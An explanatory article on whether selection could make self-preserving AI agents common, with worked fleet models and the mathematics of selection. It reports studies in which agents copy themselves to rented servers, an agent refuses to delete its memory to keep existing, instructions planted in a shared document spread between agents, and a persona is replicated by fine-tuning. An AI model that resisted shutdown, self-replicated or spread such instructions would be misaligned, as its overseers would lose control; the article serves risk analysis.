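# Differential survival and copying of self-preserving AI agents

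## What does it mean for self-preserving AI agents to be favoured by selection?

An AI agent is a computer program that uses a language model to work through a task over many steps, with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Companies start, stop and copy agents all the time, but they stop and copy some kinds more often than others. If a tendency makes some agents harder to stop, or leads people to copy them more, those agents can make up a growing share of the agents running, even if the tendency was rare at first. Biologists call this process natural selection. Researchers disagree about whether it applies to AI, in a small literature written mostly since 2023.

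Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents, and 100 of them keep running after their tasks end (all numbers here are invented). Perhaps they never write the "finished" entry that the nightly clean-up job looks for, or they keep scheduling follow-up checks. Each night the clean-up job stops half of the ordinary agents but only a tenth of the lingering ones, and nobody notices.

What happens to that 1% depends on where new agents come from. If the company launches no new ones, about 10 ordinary agents and 35 lingering ones remain after ten nights. Lingering agents then make up nearly 80% of the fleet, up from 1%, although their number has fallen by two thirds. If the company launches 5,000 new agents a day from a fixed design, and 1% of those also linger, the number of lingering agents levels off at about 500, just under 5% of the fleet. But if the company refills the fleet to 10,000 every morning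 by copying agents that are still running, including their memory and settings, lingering agents pass half the fleet on the eighth day and reach 97% within two weeks.

The clean-up job works the same way in all three versions. The version with duplication is the only one where the survivors supply the next batch and where a small initial advantage compounds while the fleet stays the same size.

### Models, agents and instances

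An agent consists of a *model* and a *scaffold*. The model is a large set of numbers, called weights, which training has adjusted so that the model turns text into a likely continuation. It does nothing between requests. The scaffold is an ordinary program that supplies instructions, tools and a memory, and calls the model repeatedly until a stopping rule applies. A *running instance* is one execution of an agent on a machine, and the *deployed population* is all the instances running at a given moment.

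A company can run thousands of instances of the same agent. Shares and totals are measured in running instances. Ending one instance leaves the model's files on the company's servers, where they can be used to start many more, but withdrawing the model can end every instance at once.

A *self-preserving disposition* is any lasting tendency that makes an agent more likely to keep running or to leave copies, whether or not the agent represents survival as a goal. The missing "finished" entry is an example if it recurs. An agent's *copy rate* is the average number of new running copies made from it per unit of time. Its *deletion rate* is the chance, per unit of time, that someone or something stops it for good. Its *growth rate* is its copy rate minus its deletion rate. One type of agent has a *selection advantage* over another to the extent that its growth rate is higher. A *lineage* is an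 agent and all the copies descended from it.

### Lewontin's three conditions

The usual test for whether selection can operate comes from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin, who reduced Darwin's argument to three principles in *The Units of Selection* (1970). Individuals in a population differ, different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates, and fitness is heritable, meaning that parents who contribute more to future generations tend to have offspring who do too. The philosopher Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory. By 1985 Lewontin was describing the conditions as both necessary and sufficient. *Evolution and Natural Selection* quotes his 1985 passage and reads it as a conditional statement that if all three hold, we should expect the trait to evolve. Applying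 the test to AI agents means finding out whether the three conditions hold for them.

Variation would mean that agents running at the same time differ in how readily they stop, or in how often they leave copies. The difference could be in the weights, the scaffold's settings or the memory an agent has built up. Companies run many models and custom set-ups side by side, so some variation is close to certain, though variation in self-preservation is less certain. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so two instances of the same agent can behave differently in the same shutdown test without any lasting difference between them.

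Selection favours self-preserving agents only if their self-preservation causes them to survive longer or be copied more. An agent with a month-long job will outlast one with a ten-minute job even if both are equally disposed to preserve themselves.

Inheritance would mean that a new agent shares the tendency that helped the agent it came from survive. Dawkins (1981), in *In Defence of Selfish Genes*, describes a prey species in which fast runners escape but differences in speed have no genetic basis. Fast runners make up most of the survivors in every generation, but they do not pass on their speed, so the species does not evolve to run faster. Similarly, the lingering agents at the company with the fixed design do well every night, but they are still only 1% of the new agents each morning.

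Lewontin required no particular mechanism of inheritance, so it could be genetic or cultural. AI agents might inherit traits through a copied file, a cloned memory, or an engineer who reuses last month's configuration because it seemed to work. However, *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) points out that advanced AI systems might design descendants with little in common with their parents after a single generation, which would considerably weaken the correlation between parents and descendants.

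### No wish to live, and no guarantee of growth

None of the three conditions requires an agent to want anything. Lewontin describes an experiment in which Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed RNA with its building blocks and an enzyme that copies it. Copying mistakes produced variants, one of which could withstand a chemical that slows copying. With the chemical present, the original RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and the resistant variant took 2.0, so the resistant variant took over the mixture, even though molecules have no foresight or malice. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute, so resistance gave no advantage. In the same way, a disposition that makes an agent hard to stop gives it no survival advantage where nobody is trying to stop agents.

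Biologists call such traits "selfish", which can be confusing. Dawkins calls behaviour selfish if it raises an entity's own chances of survival at another's expense, regardless of any psychology behind it. By that standard, he writes, an oak tree that grew fewer leaves than its optimum and so spared the saplings beneath it would count as altruistic. *Selected persistence* is persistence that is common because agents without it disappeared or left fewer copies. *Reasoned self-preservation* occurs when an agent works out that it should keep running because it has a job to finish. A single agent could show both, but seeing one in a test is not evidence of the other.

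Gaining share is also different from growing in number. In Lewontin's example, two strains of bacteria live in a broth with more than enough food. Neither takes anything from the other, but selection still occurs because one divides faster, so the slower strain's share shrinks even as its numbers grow. The reverse happens at the company that launches no new agents, where one type comes to dominate the fleet while dying out. Even if most agents still running after a month are hard to shut down, the fleet could be on its way to zero. That pattern could also arise without any inheritance, since long-lasting types are always overrepresented among those that remain (the *survivorship effect*).

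Three questions about self-preserving agents need separate answers: whether their share of the agent population would rise, whether their number would rise, and whether anyone has seen either happen outside a thought experiment.

### Where the argument comes from

The idea that evolution needs no biology owes much to Dawkins's 1976 book *The Selfish Gene*. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, give its definition of a replicator as "anything in the universe of which copies are made". The definition doesn't specify who does the copying, so if a company duplicates an AI agent, the agent's configuration is a replicator even if the agent can't copy itself. Dawkins named longevity, fecundity and fidelity as the three qualities that make a replicator successful. For AI agents, these correspond to a low deletion rate, a high copy rate and reliable inheritance. Whether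 selection requires replicators is disputed, and some accounts require only reproduction, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) notes.

A separate argument predicts self-preservation without relying on a population of agents. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain drives, meaning tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". One is self-protection, since a chess robot can't play chess once it is switched off. This is reasoned self-preservation, and it could appear in the first and only agent of its kind.

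Dan Hendrycks (2023), of the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that selection will act on AI agents because they will meet Lewontin's conditions. There will be many agents, and they will differ because users want different things from them. Each generation will resemble the last because developers copy, adapt and learn from earlier agents. Some agents will spread more than others. Competition between companies and between states then pushes people to weaken safeguards and hand over decisions to AI, so that selection shapes the outcome more and human intentions shape it less. Selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, roughly in Dawkins's sense, so the most influential agents will probably be selfish, and humans could lose control to them.

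Differential survival and copying is one step in this long argument, and it belongs to the claim that some agents will spread more than others. Hendrycks lists several traits that might help an AI spread: being useful, merely appearing useful, preserving itself, and seeking power. To illustrate self-preservation, he asks the reader to imagine two AIs, one easy to deactivate and the other so built into daily operations that switching it off is a nuisance. People switch off the first much more readily, so the second persists. One can accept this step and still reject the conclusion that selfish AIs will take over. Even if this step is wrong, that conclusion might still be reached another way, for example through power-seeking.

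The two-AI example is persuasive about survival but less so about copying. Hendrycks says that an AI that does not preserve itself is "by definition" less likely to propagate, but this doesn't follow. Customers may prefer an agent that stops on command, and a company will launch more of what customers prefer. Hendrycks himself lists usefulness, which can conflict with resistance to being stopped. Stopping an instance also does little to reduce its type's numbers if the company starts another from the same files a minute later. Nor is it clear that copies would inherit the advantage. Hendrycks's second AI is hard to remove because of where the company installed it, and a copy installed somewhere else might be easy to remove. He counts inheritance as satisfied so long as successive versions share some similarity, but Lewontin's condition requires the resemblance to extend to fitness. A successor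 can share nearly all of its ancestor's code without sharing what kept the ancestor running.

Formal models of the argument have since appeared. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), for example, builds on earlier work in which selection favours inherited behaviours that raise population growth. The argument's critics include the philosopher Maarten Boudry, who replies in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry call for immediate regulation and cite tests in which AI systems copied themselves without authorization, but they add that this is "not yet a consequence of evolution".

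### What would have to be true of real deployments

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that assessors check whether an AI system could evolve by looking for five properties: the ability to create new instances, persistence of prompts, memories or similar information from one instance to the next, a mechanism that produces variants, selection pressures, and access to an outside environment such as cloud computers. A system could have all five and still favour agents that shut down when told to. For selection to increase the share of self-preserving agents, and to keep increasing it in a fleet that the company keeps refilling, the first five conditions below must all hold. For the number of such agents to grow, the sixth must hold as well.

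1. Agents running side by side differ in how readily they stop or how often they leave copies, and the difference lasts. Repeated runs of one shutdown test on each agent would show this, if the gap between agents is clearly larger than the gap between repeat runs of the same agent.
2. The difference changes what happens to them in use. Among agents doing the same kind of job for the same operator, logs should show that those with the disposition run longer or leave more copies. Resistance in a laboratory test doesn't count if a real operator can end it with one command.
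3. The advantage survives the full accounting. An agent that lasts twice as long can still lose ground if people launch it a third as often, so copy rates and deletion rates have to come from the same deployment and the same period.
4. New agents get the disposition from agents that already had it. Rana and Singh want developers to keep lineage records for prompts, memory states, tools and model merges. Such records would show whether new launches start from a fixed design or from the state of something that was already running.
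5. The advantage lasts long enough to matter. If a company replaces its whole fleet every three months, a disposition has three months to spread, unless the replacement inherits it. The measured advantage and the dates of replacement settle this together.
6. The copy rate of the self-preserving agents exceeds their deletion rate, and there are machines for the extra copies to run on. Counts of running instances over time, together with records of where each copy started, would show it.

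## What is copied when an AI agent is copied?

Whether a copy of an AI agent inherits a self-preserving disposition depends on where that disposition is located. It could be in the model's weights, in the scaffold's text files, or in a *persona*, which is a pattern of character that a prompt or training data can bring out in a model. Each of these can be copied without the others.

| | Model weights | Scaffold files | Persona |
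|---|---|---|---|
| Size | About 1 terabyte for a large model | About 50 kilobytes | A prompt, or a few dozen training conversations |
| Cost of a copy | A long transfer, plus powerful machines to run the model | A very short upload and a cheap server | Pasting a prompt, or one short training run |
| Outside services | Computing hardware | A host, a model provider, money for both | A model that will adopt it, sometimes training access |
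| Fidelity | Exact | Exact text, but behaviour varies with the model and machine | Approximate |
| Source of variation | Further training | Any edit to the files | Rewording, new training data, a different model |

### Weights

The terabyte figure comes from *Personality Self-Replicators* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer eggsyntax, and assumes 500 billion weights at two bytes each. Uploading that much over a slow home connection of 10 megabits per second would take about nine days. Whoever receives the file needs machines large enough to run it. Once the copy is running there, the company that trained the model can't cut it off by refusing its requests.

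A copy of a language model's weight file is identical to the original. Hintze (2026) concludes in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that a model that replicates only by copying this file does not evolve, because selection has no variants to act on.

The same problem arises inside a single company's fleet. Suppose a model resists shutdown in 30% of tests, and a company runs 10,000 instances of it with identical instructions. One night the company tries to shut them all down, and about 3,000 resist. Those instances are no more disposed to resist than the others; they only drew different words from the same probabilities. If the company refills the fleet by copying them, the new instances also resist 30% of the time, no matter how often it repeats the process. Resistance might well be common in such a fleet, but it would come from training rather than from copying the instances that resisted.

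Weights vary between models, so *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats whole trained models and their lineages as the things that evolve, and counts the adjustments within a training run as the development of one individual. On this view, selection happens when people deploy one model, build successors from another and abandon a third. A disposition in the weights could spread that way, but there are far fewer models than instances, and each new model requires a training run.

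A model can also pass on traits by generating text to train another model, though much gets lost. Hintze trained an untrained copy of the network behind Qwen3-0.6B, a small open-weight model, on text sampled from the original. After 2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and about two days on a data-centre graphics processor, the copy recovered about a third of the original's lead over random guessing on a set of benchmarks. It was much better at reproducing a short program for making further copies, which Hintze had mixed in throughout training. If self-preservation passes between models this way, it would probably pass most reliably when the training text displays it often.

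### Instructions and memory

Text files are much easier to copy. OpenClaw, an open-source program that became popular in early 2026, connects a language model to messaging apps, tools and a schedule. Its *Agent workspace* documentation lists the files that define an agent, including one each for operating instructions, persona, long-term memory and a checklist for periodic wake-ups. The program loads the instructions and persona at the start of every session. According to eggsyntax, the files that make a particular agent unique total about 50 kilobytes, a twenty-millionth of the size of the weights. Anyone can download the rest of the software.

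In eggsyntax's example, a user named Alice tells her agent, BobClaw, to make a copy of itself. Using her login, BobClaw rents a server, downloads OpenClaw, transfers its own files and starts the new instance. Two agents with the same personality are now running. BobClaw did not move any model weights, since both agents can send their requests to the same model provider.

The new agent therefore needs a host for its server, a provider for its model and money for both, and any of these can fail. Copying the folder doesn't supply them. OpenClaw's documentation places model keys and other credentials outside the folder and warns users against backing them up with it. Some hosts offer free servers, and a user may have left the agent with a card number or a browser logged in to a payment account, but over time the agent would probably have to raise its own money. eggsyntax writes that many attempts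 at this currently fail. The agent could also switch to another provider or to an open-weight model. eggsyntax expects this kind of copying to do less harm than the copying of weights but to become a problem sooner, because it takes less skill.

The text arrives intact, but it doesn't fully determine how the new agent behaves. A different model may act differently on the same instructions, and the server also affects what the agent can do. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers probed a group of OpenClaw agents for two weeks. In one test, a researcher prompted an agent named Doug to explain to another, Mira, how to download research papers. The method failed at first because Mira's server had no browser and the website blocked its requests, and finding a workaround took several rounds of messages. An advantage that comes from the server, like that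 of Hendrycks's hard-to-remove AI, isn't copied with the text files.

These files come to differ during ordinary use because OpenClaw agents can rewrite them, including their own instructions. Suppose one of the 10,000 instances writes in its memory that the clean-up job stopped it before it had finished a report, and that next time it should schedule a follow-up check first. Its later sessions start with that note, and so does any agent made by copying the folder. The instance now has a lasting difference that its copies inherit, although all 10,000 instances still share the same weights.

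Biologists would call this Lamarckian inheritance, after the old theory that offspring inherit traits their parents acquired during life. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* applies the term to learned improvements that later models or agents inherit. Instructions in ordinary language also tolerate a lot of editing, so an agent can usually still work after someone adds a sentence to them. In Hintze's simplest self-copying model, which had to reproduce a short computer program, every copying error was fatal because nearly any change breaks code.

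It is less clear how much of this variation agents produce without help. Bau Lab, the Northeastern University laboratory that ran several of the agents in *Agents of Chaos*, has a web page, *OpenClaw AI Agents*, that describes them as installing their own email and fixing their own bugs without being told how. But Shapira and colleagues report that setting up email took significant human help and that the agents could rarely configure themselves reliably.

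In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) tested whether selection can act on differences in text alone. They gave arithmetic problems to groups of twenty agents that all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of every request. Agents paid a fine for wrong answers in one market and a fee for each token they produced in another. When an agent went bankrupt, the program replaced it with one that had a reworded copy of a profitable agent's prompt. No agent learned the payment rule or whether its answers were right.

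Over 25 rounds, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the first market and fell from 37% to 10% in the second, where short answers were cheaper. In eight of the second market's ten runs, the whole final population descended from a single founder. So prompts can carry enough inherited variation for selection to change a population quickly while the weights stay fixed. However, the trait under selection was not self-preservation, and the experimenters' program did all the copying and deleting.

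In another version of the experiment, with no selection, the program removed agents at random. Accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. With only ten runs, the change was not statistically significant, but it could mean that the rewording itself favoured more careful prompts. Similarly, if a model that rewrites agents' instructions tends to add lines about finishing the job at all costs, persistent agents would become common without any selection. Showing that selection favours persistence therefore requires a comparison with random removal.

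### Personas

A persona is less tied to particular files. Kulveit (2025) points out in *The Pando Problem* that the same weights can support many characters, and predicts that a character could be recreated with decent fidelity by fine-tuning a different model (training it a little further on suitable examples). If a model readily adopts personas, pasting in a prompt may be enough, and human users have already spread some personas this way.

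Researchers tested Kulveit's prediction in an experiment published in April 2026. They took a persona from Reddit, "Awakened", whose prompt includes language about "becoming" and phrases for recovering the identity. They first trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 224 conversations to make it receptive to the persona. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 then explained fine-tuning to this model and asked it, in character, what a successor should keep. Sonnet turned the answers into a specification of topics, behaviours, vocabulary and things to avoid. The two models used this specification to generate 50 new conversations, with Sonnet writing the user's side. The researchers fine-tuned a fresh GPT-4o on those 50 conversations alone, then did the same with Meta's Llama-3.3-70B.

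Fidelity was measured in two ways. In the first, each model rated seven possible identities from −2 to +2 without a persona prompt. Its score was the rating for "Awakened" minus the average of the other six. Unmodified GPT-4o scored −1.08, the receptive model +0.88 and its offspring +1.38. Llama's score rose only slightly, from +0.25 to +0.42. These figures come from only four trials per condition.

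In the second test, the receptive model, running with the persona prompt, compared pairs of answers to 50 questions and tried to pick out its own. When the offspring had the same prompt, it was right 58% of the time for GPT-4o and 52% for Llama. Neither result is reliably better than guessing, which the researchers took as a sign of successful replication.

The comparison cases weaken that reading. When GPT-4o had the prompt but no fine-tuning, the judge mistook GPT-4o's answers for its own in 39 of 50 cases. When the fine-tuned offspring had no prompt, the judge distinguished the offspring's answers from its own in 49 of 50. Most of the resemblance in this test therefore seems to come from the prompt, and the change in GPT-4o's ratings is better evidence that fine-tuning passed something on. The researchers had also reworded the judge's instructions after noticing that it favoured exaggerated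 versions of itself.

The persona had a lot of help from the experimenters, who chose it, built a model that suited it, provided Sonnet and the training access, and told it that replication was the task. The model speaking as the persona contributed the specification and its side of the conversations. The experiment covered a single generation and did not test whether the offspring would direct the making of their own copies or resist being shut down. It does suggest that a persona can survive losing access to one company's weights if someone is willing to train another model.

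### Traits from agents that are not parents

An agent can pick up a trait from any agent whose messages it reads, whereas animals get their genes from their parents. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher persuaded an agent named Ash to co-write a "constitution" and keep a link to it in its memory. The researcher, who could still edit the document, later added a holiday on which Ash was to make other agents shut down. Ash tried to make an agent named Flux shut down, and it sent the link to a third agent, Jarvis, without being asked. Agents can clearly pass instructions to one another, though this counts as inheritance only once the recipient stores the rules and acts on them. According to Bau Lab, Flux also got its initial set-up through conversation with Ash.

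Traits may also pass between models through training data that shows no visible sign of them. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported *subliminal learning*, in which a model prompted to love cats passes that preference to another model through lists of numbers. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found the effect fragile. It appeared when they trained a small add-on to the model (a method called LoRA) and disappeared when they trained all the weights. In one case, it also depended on the system prompt. A model trained on numbers from a wolf-loving model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in 13% with no system prompt. However, they studied open-weight models, and the original effect was most reliable in OpenAI's models, whose fine-tuning method is not public.

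If agents exchange instructions, a note that makes them harder to stop could spread through a fleet without anyone copying an agent. A note could also spread because agents tend to forward it, even if agents that follow it do not last as long. Records of which agent was copied from which would not show either kind of spread.

### Which unit is the agent?

*The Artificial Self* (Douglas et al., 2026) describes several things that could count as an AI's "self": the instance, the weights, the persona, the lineage or the whole scaffolded system. Self-preservation would look different for each. For the weights, it might mean preventing the model's retirement. A scaffolded system might do better by switching to a smarter model, which would leave the old weights behind. A persona could last by appearing in the training data of future models.

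When a researcher pressed the AI agent Ash to make amends for exposing private information, Ash agreed to leave the chat server but refused to delete its memory file, saying that it would cease to exist as a coherent agent. But in another test, a researcher who posed as Ash's owner got it to delete its memory and the other files that defined it.

The number of surviving agents also depends on what is counted. If a company replaces the model behind 10,000 agents but keeps their files, the old model has no running instances, but all 10,000 sets of instructions and memories are still in use. Whether a self-preserving disposition survives depends on whether it was in the weights or the files, and on how the new model responds to the files.

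## How fast can a rare disposition become common?

If copies reliably inherit a self-preserving disposition, its share of a fleet can grow like money at compound interest. How long it takes to become common depends much more on the size of its selection advantage than on how rare it was at the start. The rates in the examples below are illustrative and were not measured in deployed agents.

A hypothetical company runs one million agents. It copies ordinary agents at a rate of 0.7 per agent per week and deletes them at the same rate, so their number stays level and each lasts ten days on average. One of the million agents is harder to delete, and so are its copies.

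### How the odds grow

If a type with copy rate b and deletion rate d starts with N agents, then after t weeks it has on average

N × e^((b − d)t)

agents, where e is about 2.718. Dividing the number of lingering agents by the number of ordinary ones gives the odds, which equal 1 when each type makes up half the fleet. Writing b₁ and d₁ for the lingering type and b₀ and d₀ for the ordinary type, the division gives

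odds after t weeks = starting odds × e^(st), where s = (b₁ − b₀) + (d₀ − d₁).

The selection advantage s is how much higher a type's copy rate is than that of other types, plus how much lower its deletion rate is. Raising the copy rate by 0.05 therefore has the same effect on the type's share as lowering the deletion rate by 0.05.

How fast the lingering agent spreads depends on its deletion rate. In the slow case, the rate is 0.65 a week instead of 0.70, so s = 0.05 and the agent's average life rises from ten days to just under eleven. In the fast case, the rate is 0.20, so s = 0.5 and the average life is five weeks. If the agent starts at one in a million, its odds must grow a millionfold to reach 1, which takes 13.8/s weeks (13.8 is the natural logarithm of a million).

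| Weeks | Share when s = 0.05 | Share when s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 in a million | 0.015% |
| 20 | 2.7 in a million | 2.2% |
| 26 | 3.7 in a million | 31% |
| 28 | 4.1 in a million | 55% |
| 32 | 5 in a million | 90% |
| 52 | 13 in a million | over 99.99% |
| 276 | 50% | practically all |

So the slow type needs more than five years to reach half the fleet, and the fast type needs about 28 weeks. Both stay rare for most of that time. The fast type takes about 18 weeks to grow from one in a million to 1%, and then another 18 to grow from 1% to 99%. Even a slow type that began at one in a thousand would need 138 weeks to reach half.

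Avoiding deletion can never add more to s than the deletion rate of ordinary agents, because the best an agent can do is never be deleted. In a fleet where ordinary agents last a year on average, that limit is about 0.019 a week, and even agents that are never deleted would take almost 14 years to grow from one in a million to half the fleet. Faster copying has no such limit. Hard-to-stop agents gain most where turnover is quick. At the company in the opening example, the nightly clean-up job gave lingering agents an advantage of about 0.59 a day, so they grew from 1% to half in eight days.

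Biologists use the same formula for competing cells. *Spatial competition constrains resistance to targeted cancer therapy* uses the growth rates of cancer cell lines to predict how the lines would fare against each other. The prediction assumes that both lines grow exponentially and do not affect each other.

Anyone measuring s in a real fleet should take the difference between two growth rates, not their ratio. In *On measuring selection in experimental evolution*, Chevin (2010) criticises the common practice of reporting ratios. A type growing at 0.11 a week against 0.10 has the same ratio as one growing at 1.1 against 1.0, but the second has ten times the advantage. Six of the nine articles he surveyed gave only ratios, so readers could not recover s from them. If the number of ordinary agents in a fleet stays constant, their growth rate is zero and the ratio is undefined.

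The table also assumes that the advantage, s, stays constant. Chevin describes cases where s changes with how common each type is, and agents could easily be such a case. Nobody looks for one odd agent in a million, but once such agents make up 5% of the population, somebody will probably notice the bill and write a better clean-up job, which would reduce their advantage.

### When the machines run out

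After 276 weeks, the slow type makes up half the fleet. There are then about a million lingering agents alongside the million ordinary ones, so the company needs twice as many machines as before. If it has room for only one million agents, it must delete more or copy fewer.

Deleting the excess agents at random raises both types' deletion rates by the same amount, so s does not change. After 276 weeks, the fleet contains half a million agents of each type. The total is the same as on the first day and the number of ordinary agents has halved, but the lingering agents' share is what it would have been with unlimited machines.

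Laboratories limit the size of cell cultures in much the same way. *Mixed Wolbachia infections resolve rapidly during in vitro evolution* describes fruit-fly cells that carried two strains of a bacterium. The researchers split the cultures every week, which kept the number of cells within a set range. They estimated one strain's advantage by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the ratio of the two strains over time.

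If the company halves all copying, it also halves any advantage from faster copying but doesn't change any advantage from slower deletion. When the company copies less because the fleet is crowded, this therefore favors agents that are hard to delete over agents that people like to copy. The company could reverse the advantage of being hard to delete by removing the longest-running agents first.

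Selection stops in a full fleet if no agents are started or stopped. Chevin describes the equivalent case for two genotypes that can reach the same maximum population. As the population approaches that maximum, both stop growing and s falls to zero. Turnover, in which new agents replace stopped ones, keeps the disposition's share changing in a full fleet.

### Replacing the whole fleet

If the company replaces all its agents every 26 weeks with new ones built from a clean model, each new fleet again starts with one lingering agent in a million. In the slow case, the odds grow about 3.7-fold before each replacement, so there are never more than about four lingering agents in a million. In the fast case, the odds grow about 440,000-fold, and the lingering share reaches 31% just before each replacement.

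In the fast case, the share would peak at about 2% with a replacement every 20 weeks and at about 90% with one every 32 weeks. A type that starts at one in a million needs an s of at least 0.53 a week to reach half the fleet within 26 weeks.

Replacement reliably slows the spread of the disposition when selection is weak, but when selection is strong it works only if almost nothing carries over from the old fleet. Suppose the company keeps the memory files of one agent in a thousand, chosen at random, and the disposition is stored in those files. In the fast case, the second fleet then starts with about 300 lingering agents in a million instead of one, and 26 weeks later they make up 99% of it. In the slow case, keeping the same share of files makes almost no difference.

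### Most new lineages die out by chance

The exponential curve describes an average, so it doesn't predict what will happen to a single agent. Someone may delete that agent on the first day, before anyone has copied it, in which case its advantage has no effect.

Let q be the probability that the lineage of one agent eventually dies out. The next event in the agent's life is deletion with probability d/(b + d), or copying with probability b/(b + d). After copying there are two agents, and for the lineage to end, both of their lineages must die out, which has probability q². So

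q = d/(b + d) + (b/(b + d)) × q².

This equation has two solutions, 1 and d/b. If the copy rate b is higher than the deletion rate d, the extinction probability is d/b; otherwise extinction is certain. The inverse, b/d, is the reproduction number R. The type's own growth rate matters here, not its advantage over other types.

If the company copies a lingering agent at 0.11 a day, slightly more often than the rest, and deletes it at the usual 0.10, its lineage eventually dies out with probability 0.10/0.11, or 91%. A formula in *Birth and death processes in phylogenetics and population genetics* implies that 49% of such lineages are gone within ten days and 86% within 100. The few that last have usually had a lucky start, and those still alive after 100 days average about 20 agents. The exponential curve gives only 2.7 because it includes the lineages that died out in the average.

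Lowering the deletion rate adds as much to a disposition's growth rate as raising the copy rate by the same amount, but it does more to keep a rare disposition from dying out. If both rates start at 0.10 a day, raising the copy rate to 0.19 gives a growth rate of 0.09 and a 53% chance of dying out. Lowering the deletion rate to 0.01 instead gives the same growth rate but only a 10% chance of dying out, because each agent is more likely to last until it is first copied.

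R. A. Fisher worked on this argument in 1922. According to *Fisher’s historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio*, he saw that the carriers of a new mutation can be treated separately from the rest of the population while they are very rare. J. B. S. Haldane later provided a rule of thumb, given in *Haldane’s formula in Cannings models*. In a large population of constant size, the probability that a type with a small advantage takes over is about twice its advantage per generation, divided by the variance in the number of offspring. The agent in the example leaves 1.1 copies on average where an ordinary agent leaves one, so its advantage is 0.1 per generation. The variance is about 2, so the rule gives 10%, close to the exact 9%.

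The variance could be much larger in a real fleet, because operators may copy one agent many times and most agents never. If one agent in a hundred serves as a template for a hundred copies each generation, the variance is 99, and the same advantage gives a new type only about a 0.2% chance. Growth in the fleet raises that chance. According to *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context*, the chance almost never exceeds twice the advantage when population size is constant, but it can during a sustained increase. Companies that are rapidly adding agents would therefore lose fewer new lineages, both harmless and harmful.

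A disposition is more likely to last if it arises in several agents. If each founder's lineage has a 91% chance of dying out, 25 independent founders all fail about 9% of the time, and 50 all fail less than 1% of the time. On average, it takes eleven founders to produce one lasting lineage. These figures depend on the strong assumption that the founders are independent. If all 25 agents escape deletion through the same gap in the same clean-up script, one repair can end every lineage.

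### When a costly disposition keeps coming back

If customers prefer agents that stop on command, a self-preserving agent can be copied so much less often that its longer life doesn't make up for it. Selection then works against the disposition but doesn't necessarily eliminate it.

Suppose ordinary agents acquire the disposition at rate m, perhaps from a model that rewrites their instructions. Let c be the cost, meaning the amount by which the growth rate of lingering agents falls short of that of ordinary ones. If q is now the lingering share, new cases raise it at a rate of m(1 − q), while selection lowers it at a rate of cq(1 − q). The two cancel when

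q = m/c.

Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*, derives the same formula for harmful mutations, a result that goes back to Haldane. The formula rests on the assumption that agents do not lose the disposition again, and it applies only when m is smaller than c. If new cases arise faster than selection removes them, the whole fleet ends up with the disposition even though selection acts against it.

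If one ordinary agent in a thousand acquires the disposition each week and its selective disadvantage is 0.05 a week, its share settles at 2%. In the million-agent fleet, that is 20,000 agents with the disposition, even though selection works against them. With a disadvantage of 0.5 a week, the share settles at 0.2%, or 2,000 agents. A steady minority of hard-to-stop agents would therefore not be evidence that selection favours them.

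Periodically replacing the agents does little to reduce this minority. In the 2% case, the share rises from zero back to about 1.4% after 26 weeks, because the new agents acquire the disposition just as the old ones did. The company would have to lower m instead, for example by checking what the rewriting model adds.

Dispositions that help their carriers also spread faster if they keep arising in new agents. With new cases arising at the same rate of one in a thousand a week, the slow type reaches half the fleet in about 77 weeks instead of 276, and the fast type in about 12 instead of 28. Either type is also very unlikely to die out by chance, because the million-agent fleet produces about a thousand new carriers in the first week. A 26-week replacement schedule, which held the fast type to 31% in the earlier calculation, would now come far too late. How often a disposition arises may matter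 as much as how much it helps, and assuming a one-in-a-million start underestimates the speed of spread if the disposition comes from training that many agents share.

### The Price equation and faithful copying

George Price, a chemist who turned to evolutionary theory, found a way to separate what selection does to a population from everything else that changes it. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes his equation in essentially this form:

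Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz).

Here z is the trait. For a disposition that an agent either has or lacks, z is 1 or 0, so the average z̄ is the share of agents that have it. The fitness w is the number of successors an agent leaves, divided by the fleet average. *Multiscale selection in spatially structured populations* counts an individual among its own successors if it is still alive at the end of the period. This suits agents because w then includes both survival and copying. Δz is the difference in z between an agent and the average of its successors.

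The first term, the covariance of fitness and trait, is the selection term. It is positive if agents with the disposition leave more successors than agents without it. The second, the transmission term, is the average difference in the trait between agents and their successors, weighted by the number of successors each agent leaves.

In a hypothetical example, 100 of a company's 1,000 agents linger. An overnight clean-up job stops 10 of the lingering agents and 450 of the 900 ordinary ones. The company then makes 60 copies of lingering agents and 450 copies of ordinary ones. Counting survivors and copies, the lingering agents now have 150 successors and the ordinary agents have 900. If every copy is faithful, the lingering share rises from 10% to 14.3% (150 out of 1,050), and the selection term accounts for the whole gain of 4.3 percentage points.

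But suppose that 45 of the 60 copies of lingering agents leave out the memory file containing the disposition. Then only 105 of the 1,050 agents linger, or exactly 10%. The selection term is still 4.3 points, and the transmission term is −4.3 points. If all 60 copies leave out the file, the share falls to 8.6%, even though lingering agents still survived the clean-up job far more often than ordinary ones.

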